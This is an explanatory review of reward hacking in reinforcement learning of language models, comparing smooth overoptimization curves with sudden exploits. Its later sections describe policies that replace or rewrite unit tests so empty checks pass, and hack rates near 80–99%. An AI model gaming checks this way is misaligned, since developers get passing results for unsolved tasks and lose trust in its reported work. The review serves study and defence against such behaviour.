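# Gradual Decline or Sudden Exploit: How Proxy Rewards Fail over Long Reinforcement Learning Runs

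## What a proxy reward is and what the two models predict

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and learns to score higher. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer grades them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers do this late in training, once the model writes fluently, to make it more helpful or better at mathematics and programming.

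In reinforcement learning, the score used to train a language model is seldom exactly what the developers want. They may want good summaries but score them with a network that estimates what readers like, or want working programs but score them by whether they pass some tests. Such a score is called a proxy reward. A run that raises it for long enough can leave the language model worse at the task than it was halfway through. Researchers have described this decline in two ways. In the gradual model, real quality rises, levels off and then falls along a smooth curve. In the sudden model, quality follows its normal course until the language model produces a trick that earns the score without doing the work, and the trick takes over within a few dozen training steps. Whether the early part of a run helps predict the late part depends on which model is correct.

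### How a training step works

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this setting is simpler than textbook reinforcement learning because an episode usually consists of one prompt and one response, and the policy receives one reward for the whole response.

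After scoring a batch of responses, the training algorithm needs to know which of them did better than expected. The number for this is the advantage, a response's score minus some baseline. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the response up and a negative one pushes it down. Older methods train a second network to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets it from the other responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of G responses (64 in that work), the scorer returns r₁ to r_G, and response i receives

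A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Every token of the response gets the same value. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the simplest case, where each score is 0 or 1. If one of eight responses passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing response gets +2.65 and each failing one gets −0.38. If four pass, each passing response gets +1 and each failing one gets −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

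The formula has no term for how a response passed, so a trick and an honest solution in the same group get the same advantage. The trick's advantage is largest on prompts where the rest of the group fails, and zero where every honest response also passes. A behaviour that appears in none of the sampled responses gets no advantage, though updates to other responses may still shift its probability a little.

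### Proxy reward and true reward

True reward measures what the developers wanted, and proxy reward is the score that training raises. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between them, for a given prompt and response, the proxy gap. They call a reward misspecified when the proxy ranks responses in a different order from the true objective. The harm comes from the wrong ranking. A proxy that overrated every response by the same amount would not change GRPO's updates, because subtracting the group mean would cancel the error.

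Proxies come from several sources. A reward model is a neural network that learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and then scores new responses. It might give 1.3 to one summary of a news article and 0.4 to another. Because it is learned, it can pick up misleading patterns from its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the network may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. A judge is a language model instructed to grade responses, often against a rubric that might give one point for naming a source and one for answering the question.

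A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects an output. For code, the standard verifier is a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. For mathematics, it is an exact match with the known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with such a check. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) presents this as a way to remove the subjectivity of human preferences. It does, but an output can still pass the check without doing the task correctly. Ten unit tests cover only ten inputs, and a matching final answer earns full marks whether the policy derived it or guessed.

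Ordinary training uses a proxy because the true reward is hard to measure. Experiments therefore use a stand-in for the true reward, called gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a fixed, large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. An exact check, where one exists, can also serve as gold reward, provided that the training algorithm never receives its result. Overoptimization is the stretch of a run in which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls.

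### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually measure how much training has changed the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy. This is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability now and its probability before training. Suppose one in a thousand responses from the initial policy ended with a joke, and after training all of them do, with nothing else changed. Each such response is now a thousand times as likely, so the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Gao and colleagues plot their results against the square root of the KL divergence, d, because KL behaves like a squared distance. In this example, d is about 2.6.

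Within one kind of training, d shows how far a run has gone, since it rises as the run continues. It is a poor measure for comparing different methods, and the same researchers caution that a small, well-aimed change could transform a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. Many recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Lambert reports that developers who train with verifiers now often turn that penalty off.

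### Exploits, hack rate and onset

An exploit is a specific behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment where exploits can be identified exactly. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. Proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A hack is a response with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0. The hack rate, h, is the fraction of sampled responses that use an exploit (12 out of 400 is 3%), and h₀ is its value before training.

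Other experimenters define a hack differently. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, award partial credit, so they need thresholds. In their fixed test set, a hack scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and under 0.1 on the complete ones. Solutions that pass the proxy tests but get an intermediate score on the complete ones form a separate class. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, also count a correct program as a hack if the policy has attached a rigged test to it. The hack rate can therefore rise under their rule while true reward holds steady, whereas every hack under the Countdown-Code rule earns zero true reward.

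Onset is the first training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold. If the hack rate is 0.02 at step 100, 0.12 at step 110 and 0.55 at step 118, onset falls at step 118 for a threshold of one half, which Deng and colleagues use, and at step 110 for a threshold of one tenth. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is stricter, requiring both the gap between proxy and true reward and the shortcut behaviour to pass their thresholds. It tries 12 pairs of thresholds and keeps the most common onset step, which makes the result somewhat less arbitrary. Under any of these definitions, a run that never crosses has no onset. Deng and colleagues assign such runs the last step of the run, so a set with many of them will look more uniform than it is.

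### The two claims

Under the gradual model, true reward should be a smooth function of d with few free parameters (Gao and colleagues use two). One curve should cover the rise, the peak and the fall, so parameters fitted to an early stretch of the run should predict the rest. The number of parameters has to be small because a curve with enough of them can fit any run after the fact without predicting anything.

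The argument for a gradual decline is that a learned reward model is slightly wrong about many things, including length and tone, and each update moves the policy a little toward all of these errors at once. No single sampled response matters much. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline to come from responses drifting outside the range of the reward model's training data, and this drift is gradual.

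In the sudden model, true reward changes only through honest learning until a sampled response contains an exploit. That response gets full marks, and its advantage is large if the rest of its group failed. The next batches contain more responses like it, and the exploit spreads across prompts until it supplies most of the reward. Data from before the exploit appears are little help in predicting when it will appear, because the measured scores look the same whether it is ten steps away or a thousand. They also don't predict how far true reward will fall, since that depends on what the exploit does. True reward falls much further if responses rewrite the tests and solve nothing than if programs skip one rare edge case and still mostly work.

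Gao and colleagues wrote that policies able to manipulate the proxy might cause phase changes that break the fitted trends, and they advised caution in extrapolating.

### What would tell them apart

The two models differ in how much warning they predict before true reward falls. On the gradual model, gains in true reward shrink before they turn negative, and the gap between proxy and true reward widens over the same stretch, so anyone who can measure true reward can see the peak coming. On the sudden model, both curves look normal until shortly before the fall. But the policy may be changing even while its reward curve is flat, and Beigi and colleagues look for such changes in three ways. They have other language models read the policy's written reasoning for signs that it has learned what the tests check and miss. They also ask copies of the policy saved at different points in the run whether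 each of a fixed set of solutions is correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Because the solutions stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the policy. They then examine the policy's internal activations on the same questions. If these signals rose reliably while the rate of reward hacking was still near zero, the fall would be sudden in behaviour but foreseeable, and only a weaker form of the sudden model would hold.

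The timing of onset in repeated runs is a second kind of evidence. The runs share a recipe (the initial policy, the prompts and their order, and the settings) and differ only in the random seed, which determines the responses the policy happens to sample. If the decline comes from many small errors, their effects average out and the runs should peak at nearly the same point. If it starts only when the policy happens to sample a rare exploit, the peaks should scatter. For example, if an exploit turns up once in 100,000 responses and each step samples 1,000, it first appears after 100 steps on average, but it appears within the first 10 steps in about one run in ten and has still not appeared by step 200 in about one in seven. Deng and colleagues therefore define the prediction target as a probability distribution over onset steps for a given recipe. A lack of scatter doesn't rule out an exploit,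 though. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a hundred would appear about ten times in the first step of every run, so the seed would have little effect on when it was discovered, however fast it spread afterwards.

It also matters whether one behaviour accounts for the loss. When every hack has a true reward of zero, average true reward equals (1 − h) × q, where h is the fraction of responses that hack and q is the average true reward of the rest. Suppose true reward drops from 0.60 to 0.30. If h has risen from zero to one half and q is still 0.60, the exploit explains the entire loss. If h is still near zero and q has halved, the policy has got worse across the board. Sorting the hacks by type makes the test more precise, and Khalifa and colleagues sort them by whether the response altered the test file, the target or the given numbers. An exploit that nobody has listed will still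 be mistaken for general decline. Exploits may also be concentrated on prompts that the policy could not solve anyway, in which case the remaining prompts are easier and q is too high. Comparing the same prompts before and after corrects for this.

The most direct test is to fit a curve to the early part of a run and check whether it predicts the later part. Success is stronger evidence if the researchers chose the formula before seeing the later data, since a formula chosen with the whole run in view is more likely to fit. Gao and colleagues use the phrase "true advance prediction" only for a case in which they chose the formula first. If the fit breaks sharply where one exploit takes over, that counts heavily against the gradual model. A fit that holds counts less against the sudden model, which also predicts a normal curve until an exploit turns up. It becomes strong evidence only if the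 proxy had an exploit within the policy's reach and the run was long enough for the policy to sample it.

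## The case for gradual decline: fitted curves of true reward

The view that true reward follows a smooth, predictable curve goes back to experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022. Researchers already knew that a language model gets worse when trained too hard against a reward model, but they had not measured the decline carefully because fitting a curve takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a separate reward model in place of human judges.

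### The experiment

The judge had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that follows written instructions. Its score served as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompts and marked the one the judge scored higher as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for checking and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

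They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The main runs had no penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy. The second was best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt and the method keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimization against the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms throughout.

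Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means a gain of one standard deviation.

The design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gold model is itself an imperfect substitute for people, which the researchers list as the main limitation of their work.

### The two formulas

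Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R depended on distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in a different way for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The fitted coefficients α and β differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, α sets how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks as the policy moves further away.

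The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and comes back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At the peak, the bracket in the formula equals β, so the peak's height is βd*. Gold reward returns to its starting value when log d = α/β, which is at d = e × d*, or about 2.7d*. Since KL is the square of d, the policy's KL is then e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

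With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve peaks at d* = exp(2.33) ≈ 10.3, where its height is about 3.1.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 27 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 (peak) | 106 | 3.1 |
| 15.5 | 239 | 2.8 |
| 20.6 | 425 | 1.9 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0 |

Changing the coefficients rescales the curve but doesn't change its shape. If c is the distance as a multiple of d*, gold reward as a fraction of its peak is always c(1 − log c). Halfway to the peak, the policy already has 85% of its maximum gain. In the example, gold reward rises by about 2.6 between d = 0 and d = 5.2, but by only about 0.5 between d = 5.2 and d = 10.3. Under the gradual model, this slowdown is the advance warning of the peak.

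The peak's position is very sensitive to β because β appears in an exponent. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak from about 10.3 to about 20.1.

### How well the curves predicted

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, which is a KL of about 6 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). The formula still fit when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula is written in terms of d, which this sixtyfold increase in n raises by only about 30%, from about 2.4 to about 3.2.

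For reinforcement learning, the evidence is weaker. The researchers fitted the curve to the low-KL part of each run and extended it to the rest, and they report that the extrapolations were good. However, they had chosen the logarithmic form after trying several on the full set of curves. The test shows that this formula can predict the later part of a run from two coefficients fitted early, but not that anyone would have picked the formula without seeing how the runs ended.

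In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit proxies of every size, and β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. A developer who had measured a few small reward models could therefore estimate where the peak would lie for a larger one. Trends with the amount of training data were less regular. More comparisons produced higher gold scores and less decline, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

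Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster, but it did not when they compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This supports the gradual model because it suggests that the location of the peak depends on the reward model's flaws and only a little on the policy's skill at finding them. But two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers thought neither policy could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

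A KL penalty did not help either. At a given distance from the initial policy, gold reward was nearly the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

The proxy scores were hard to fit. A straight line in d did not fit well for best-of-n, and the formulas that worked for gold reward underestimated the proxy at high KL. This limits the practical use of the result, because the proxy reward is the one developers can see in ordinary training.

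The curve is also smooth only because it averages over many questions, whose gold rewards jump at different values of n. On a single question, the gold reward jumps up or down whenever a new response gets the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy rated far higher and the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Averaging would not smooth out a trick that started winning on most questions at the same n.

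### What α and β stand for

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They use an existing classification of the ways this can happen.

They link α to selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart in the classification. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error. Selecting the highest proxy scores then favors both good responses and lucky errors. If the gold score and the error are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward raises expected gold reward by the gold variance divided by the total variance. With an error variance one third as large as the gold variance, that is 0.75 points. The fraction is never negative, so such noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but can't make it fall. A proxy can also rely on a feature that is only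 correlated with quality, as length may be with informativeness, and the researchers expect this to look much the same in their data.

The fall must therefore have another cause. They attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, the policy's drift away from the reward model's training data, and they interpret β as a measure of that drift. The smooth drop in β for larger reward models fits this explanation, since a larger network may well generalize better to unfamiliar text. It remains an interpretation, because they did not directly test whether the responses on the falling side of the curve are the unfamiliar ones.

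The reading yields a testable prediction. Suppose developers train a fresh reward model on new comparisons k times during a run, at equal intervals of d. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes R = d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak then moves from d* to k × d*, so four rounds of fresh data would let the policy travel four times as far before true reward declines. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to others and noted that the benefit must run out at some value of k.

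### The same curve in other settings

The basic pattern also holds outside OpenAI's models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduces it in an appendix with the open Pythia models and a different gold model, for both best-of-n and PPO. The decline under best-of-n was hard to see at first because a large enough n was impractical. Adding 25% label noise to the reward models' training data made it visible. This fits the idea that worse proxies peak earlier, but it also means that a modest experiment can stop too early to show the decline.

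More surprisingly, overoptimization also occurs in methods with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses, adjusting its weights to favour the preferred one, without sampling new responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested seven settings of the KL constraint and used GPT-4's preference between each model's summaries and reference summaries as gold reward. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The runs with looser constraints did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse.

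The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that a parabola in d fitted about equally well. The two curves are similar near the peak and diverge after it. If both start at zero, the parabola in d returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak and the logarithmic curve at 7.4 times, so data that can't separate them are weak evidence about how long the decline will take. *RePO* (2025) fits the same formula but replaces d with the average margin by which the model favours preferred responses over rejected ones. Because the formula still fits with a different horizontal axis, these results suggest that the data support a single smooth hump more firmly than this particular equation. Each point in these plots comes from a separate run or checkpoint, so the fits don't test whether the early part of one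 run predicts the rest of it.

During DPO training, the policy never receives a reward for a response it sampled, so the algorithm can't reinforce a trick the policy happens to find, yet the hump still appears. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to the training objective, which compares only the responses in the dataset and leaves the probability of all others loosely constrained. In a toy problem with a handful of possible sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. Gradual decline therefore doesn't require the discovery of an exploit. In reinforcement learning, where the policy can discover one, gradual decline and an exploit could occur in the same run.

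Policy size mattered in this experiment, unlike in Gao and colleagues' own. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better. This is probably because the policy is also the reward model under DPO, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that true reward peaks later with larger reward models.

### Why reward rises with the square root

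Theory accounts for the rising part of the curve better than for the fall. To gain true reward, a policy has to shift probability toward better responses, which increases its KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose the initial policy chooses responses without regard to their gold rewards, which are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a KL divergence of K, a standard inequality then limits the average gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d = √K, the upper limit on the gain is linear in d.

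Several analyses derive ceilings of this sort. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bases its ceiling on how often the initial policy produces extreme rewards, and attributes the decline in gold reward to overestimation by the proxy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper limit on the gain in true reward from selecting with a proxy.

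Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data. A proxy trained on M comparisons carries limited information about which responses are good, however hard the policy optimizes against it. Where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

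With 300,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 0.01, the data term is about 8.7. The limit grows with the square root of KL up to about 8.7 nats, then stays flat. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the data term, and so the useful KL budget, by only about 0.7 nats.

To test the dependence on data, they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log M explained 99.0%. The square root of log M fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or the square root of M fitted much worse.

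Aouad and colleagues write that their bounds explain the square-root law precisely, which is true only of the rise. A flat ceiling is compatible with a plateau, a slow decline or a collapse, and their main fits use only the height of each peak. They also ran no reinforcement learning and name actual policy training as future work. Their second method, exponential tilting, reweights sampled responses by proxy score to approximate the result of ideal training with a KL penalty.

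Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must exceed the theoretical ceiling when d is small enough. With the invented coefficients above and σ = 1, this happens whenever d is below about 0.25. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated much worse. A power law also made the slope finite, but it needed a third parameter and its best fits were close to the logarithm anyway. They kept the logarithmic form because it worked best over the range they measured. None of the work described here derives it from first principles.

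### Why the curve turns down

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out when true reward has a turning point as best-of-n and similar methods select responses more strongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes that analysis as showing that true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimization favours.

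Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as true reward plus an error and study how often that error is extreme. The error is light-tailed if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as with financial returns.

When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain proxy reward with very little KL divergence from the initial policy. If the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such a response one time in a thousand raises its average proxy reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in a million, the gain is just as large and the KL is about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies exist with arbitrarily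 high proxy reward, KL arbitrarily close to zero, and true reward no better than at the start. On Gao and colleagues' axes, proxy reward could rise sharply at the far left of the plot while gold reward stayed flat, and no KL limit would prevent it. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL would grow in practice.

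If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, they prove instead that true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, so it has no peak.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores on the chat model's text looked approximately normal, but the larger reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores, using a technique designed to attack safety training. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by two or three hundredths of a point.

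Reward models look light-tailed, which should mean no decline in true reward if their errors are independent of quality. Because Gao and colleagues did observe a decline, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are not independent. Their counterexample shows how little dependence is needed. True reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but gives mediocre ones, those within one standard deviation of the mean, a random error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Mild selection on the proxy raises true reward because it filters out bad responses. Under extreme selection, the top scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and average true reward falls back to 0. True reward rises and falls smoothly without an exploit in the usual sense,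 because the proxy is unreliable for mediocre responses.

This agrees with Gao and colleagues' account of β, where the unreliable region is text unlike the training data. It doesn't show which responses are at fault, and Kwa and colleagues say more research is needed on why high-error responses have low quality. They also don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors that open ones lack, or that a stronger search would have found extreme scores in the open models too. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of the length they searched, so a reward model that gives no extreme scores to tens of thousands of samples may still give an enormous score to a few of the rest.

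## The case for sudden exploits: jumps in trained agents and coding models

The smooth curves above come from policies that write text and reward models that score it. The evidence for sudden failure comes mostly from policies that take actions, such as steering cars in a simulator or submitting code that a computer runs and tests. These policies can sometimes earn the proxy reward through a completely different plan of action, and they can switch to it abruptly.

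### Jumps in simulated agents

Researchers had shared anecdotes about such switches for years before Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt measured them systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained small neural networks, not language models, in four simulated environments. The tasks were to control some of the cars on a road network, set the level of social distancing in a city during the COVID-19 epidemic, dose insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

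Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, each paired with a true reward that they could compute. Some proxies gave a real goal too little weight. Others measured a related but different quantity, or measured the right one in only part of the area. The researchers then gave the agents more "optimization power", mostly by using larger networks, with parameter counts that varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. As a check, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations.

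Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward. Four of those drops were sudden, three in the traffic simulator and one in the epidemic simulator. Pan and colleagues call these phase transitions, meaning thresholds where the agent's behaviour changes in kind. The fifth drop, in the insulin agent, came without a jump.

Their main example is a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward is based on commute time, and the proxy uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. As an invented example, suppose 20 highway cars and one merging car each have two kilometres to drive. If the car merges, the highway cars take 100 seconds each and the merging car takes 110. If it stops, the highway cars take 90 seconds each, and the stopped car is still on the ramp when the simulation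 ends at 600 seconds. Stopping raises average speed from 19.9 to 21.2 metres per second, so it earns more proxy reward, but it also raises average travel time from 100 to 114 seconds. Among 23 networks of various sizes trained on this task, Pan and colleagues labelled 7 as problematic based on their true reward, after leaving out the ambiguous ones.

The epidemic case is less clear-cut. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This behavior counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people before they can see a reason for it.

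All four jumps appeared as network size increased. Each point on those plots is a separate trained network, so the plots show the effect of training a larger network, not of training one network for longer. Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training steps in one environment, Riverraid, with a proxy that under-penalized jerky movement. True reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. They marked no jump there, and the gradual model predicts this rise and fall. Finer control of the cars lowered true reward while the proxy stayed about level, and better observations in the epidemic simulation lowered true reward slightly. They marked no jump in either case.

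So the study bears on long runs only by analogy. A policy also becomes more capable as it trains, and during one run it might cross the kind of threshold that Pan and colleagues found between networks. Gao and colleagues, however, saw almost no difference between policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both results can hold if size matters only when the larger policy can carry out a plan that the smaller one can't. Stopping the car is such a plan, and Gao and colleagues' policies may have had nothing like it available to them.

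### A loophole in programming tasks

Training runs on language models provide a step-by-step record of a single policy, which is missing for the simulated agents. One open environment uses problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and checks each solution with a test function that the prompt mentions by name. Its developers deliberately left a loophole that lets a response replace the test function with its own. The prompt doesn't mention the loophole.

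They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard problems for 200 steps of GRPO, with 256 responses per step. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for correct formatting. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems, and only 0.09% of its responses tried to replace the tests.

In every run without a countermeasure, responses that passed only their own tests outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. The developers then tested the trained policies on 113 new problems, changing the name of the test function so that a memorized name would not help. The policies used the loophole 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. Policies trained on the same problems with the loophole closed almost never did either. Near the end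 of some runs, correct responses that also replaced the tests became rarer as incorrect ones that replaced the tests took over, so the policy was losing correct solutions it had been able to produce.

The result depends somewhat on the prompt's wording. In one run, the prompt explained that the test function raises an error when a solution fails, and the final hack rate was only about 21%. The developers ran that version once, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was luck.

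### Failing at the exploit before succeeding

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, ran a similar experiment on two other models and found a stranger sequence. They also used medium and hard LeetCode problems and let the policy rewrite the tests without prompting it to. They chose Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B because both date from before reinforcement learning with verifiers became a standard part of training, so any hacking would come from Wu and Tang's own runs and not from an earlier one.

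From the first step, a large share of responses rewrote the tests. Almost all of these failed because the new tests still checked the program against particular cases, which it didn't pass. The rewriting therefore earned almost no reward and became less common over roughly the first 10 steps. From about step 10 to step 25, the policies mostly wrote honest solutions, few of which worked. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but the new tests checked nothing and so could not fail. This form of rewriting dominated the rest of the 200 steps. The pattern appeared in both models and across five random seeds.

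By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time on new LeetCode problems and Llama 78.9%. When Wu and Tang evaluated the trained models with the tests protected, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, against 15.2% for the same model trained without write access, and Llama solved 1.9% against 6.8%. The losses were much smaller on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems: 57.3% against 68.2% for Phi-4-mini and 43.2% against 48.7% for Llama. This looks more like hacking displacing problem-solving on familiar prompts than a general loss of programming skill. Wu and Tang repeated the unprotected runs with Qwen3-4B and got a hack rate of 79.0%, the same as in the other environment.

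Wu and Tang suspected that the rewriting returned because honest solutions earned so little reward. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to the exploit, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. They then kept the easier problems but capped the number of correct responses per step that could contribute to the update, with caps from 50 down to 10. In both models, the lower the cap, the shorter the honest period and the earlier the exploit took over.

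This is unsurprising given how GRPO computes advantages. In a group of 16 responses, one successful rewrite among 15 failures gets an advantage of about 3.9, but if 12 honest solutions also pass, the advantage is only about 0.5. Problems well beyond the policy's ability therefore provide nearly ideal conditions for an exploit to start.

Wu and Tang also suggest that the policies indirectly learned what passable output looks like during the honest stretch, which prepared them for the better exploit. The cap experiment doesn't fit this well. If the policies needed the honest practice, reducing its reward should have delayed the second strategy, but that strategy came sooner.

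### How much of a start an exploit needs

In the LeetCode runs, the exploit already appeared at some rate before training. Researchers can vary that starting rate in Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which the policy can edit both the problem file and the test file. Khalifa and colleagues began by training eight open models on it directly, with the proxy reward and a small formatting reward. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, although the loophole was available throughout training.

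Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate responses from a stronger one, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 responses from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a common way of cleaning such data. But o4-mini had occasionally rigged the test, without being asked to, when it could not find a solution. Those responses passed too, and made up 1.2% of the set, or about 190 examples.

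After training on this set, the models still hacked at a rate of nearly zero. Once reinforcement learning began, the models that learned the exploit did so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at hack rates between 80% and 90%, and Qwen2.5-7B exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the rigged examples from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero for the whole run and true reward reached about 0.78. Both runs had the same loophole, so the difference came from the rigged examples, which made up 1.2% of the imitation data.

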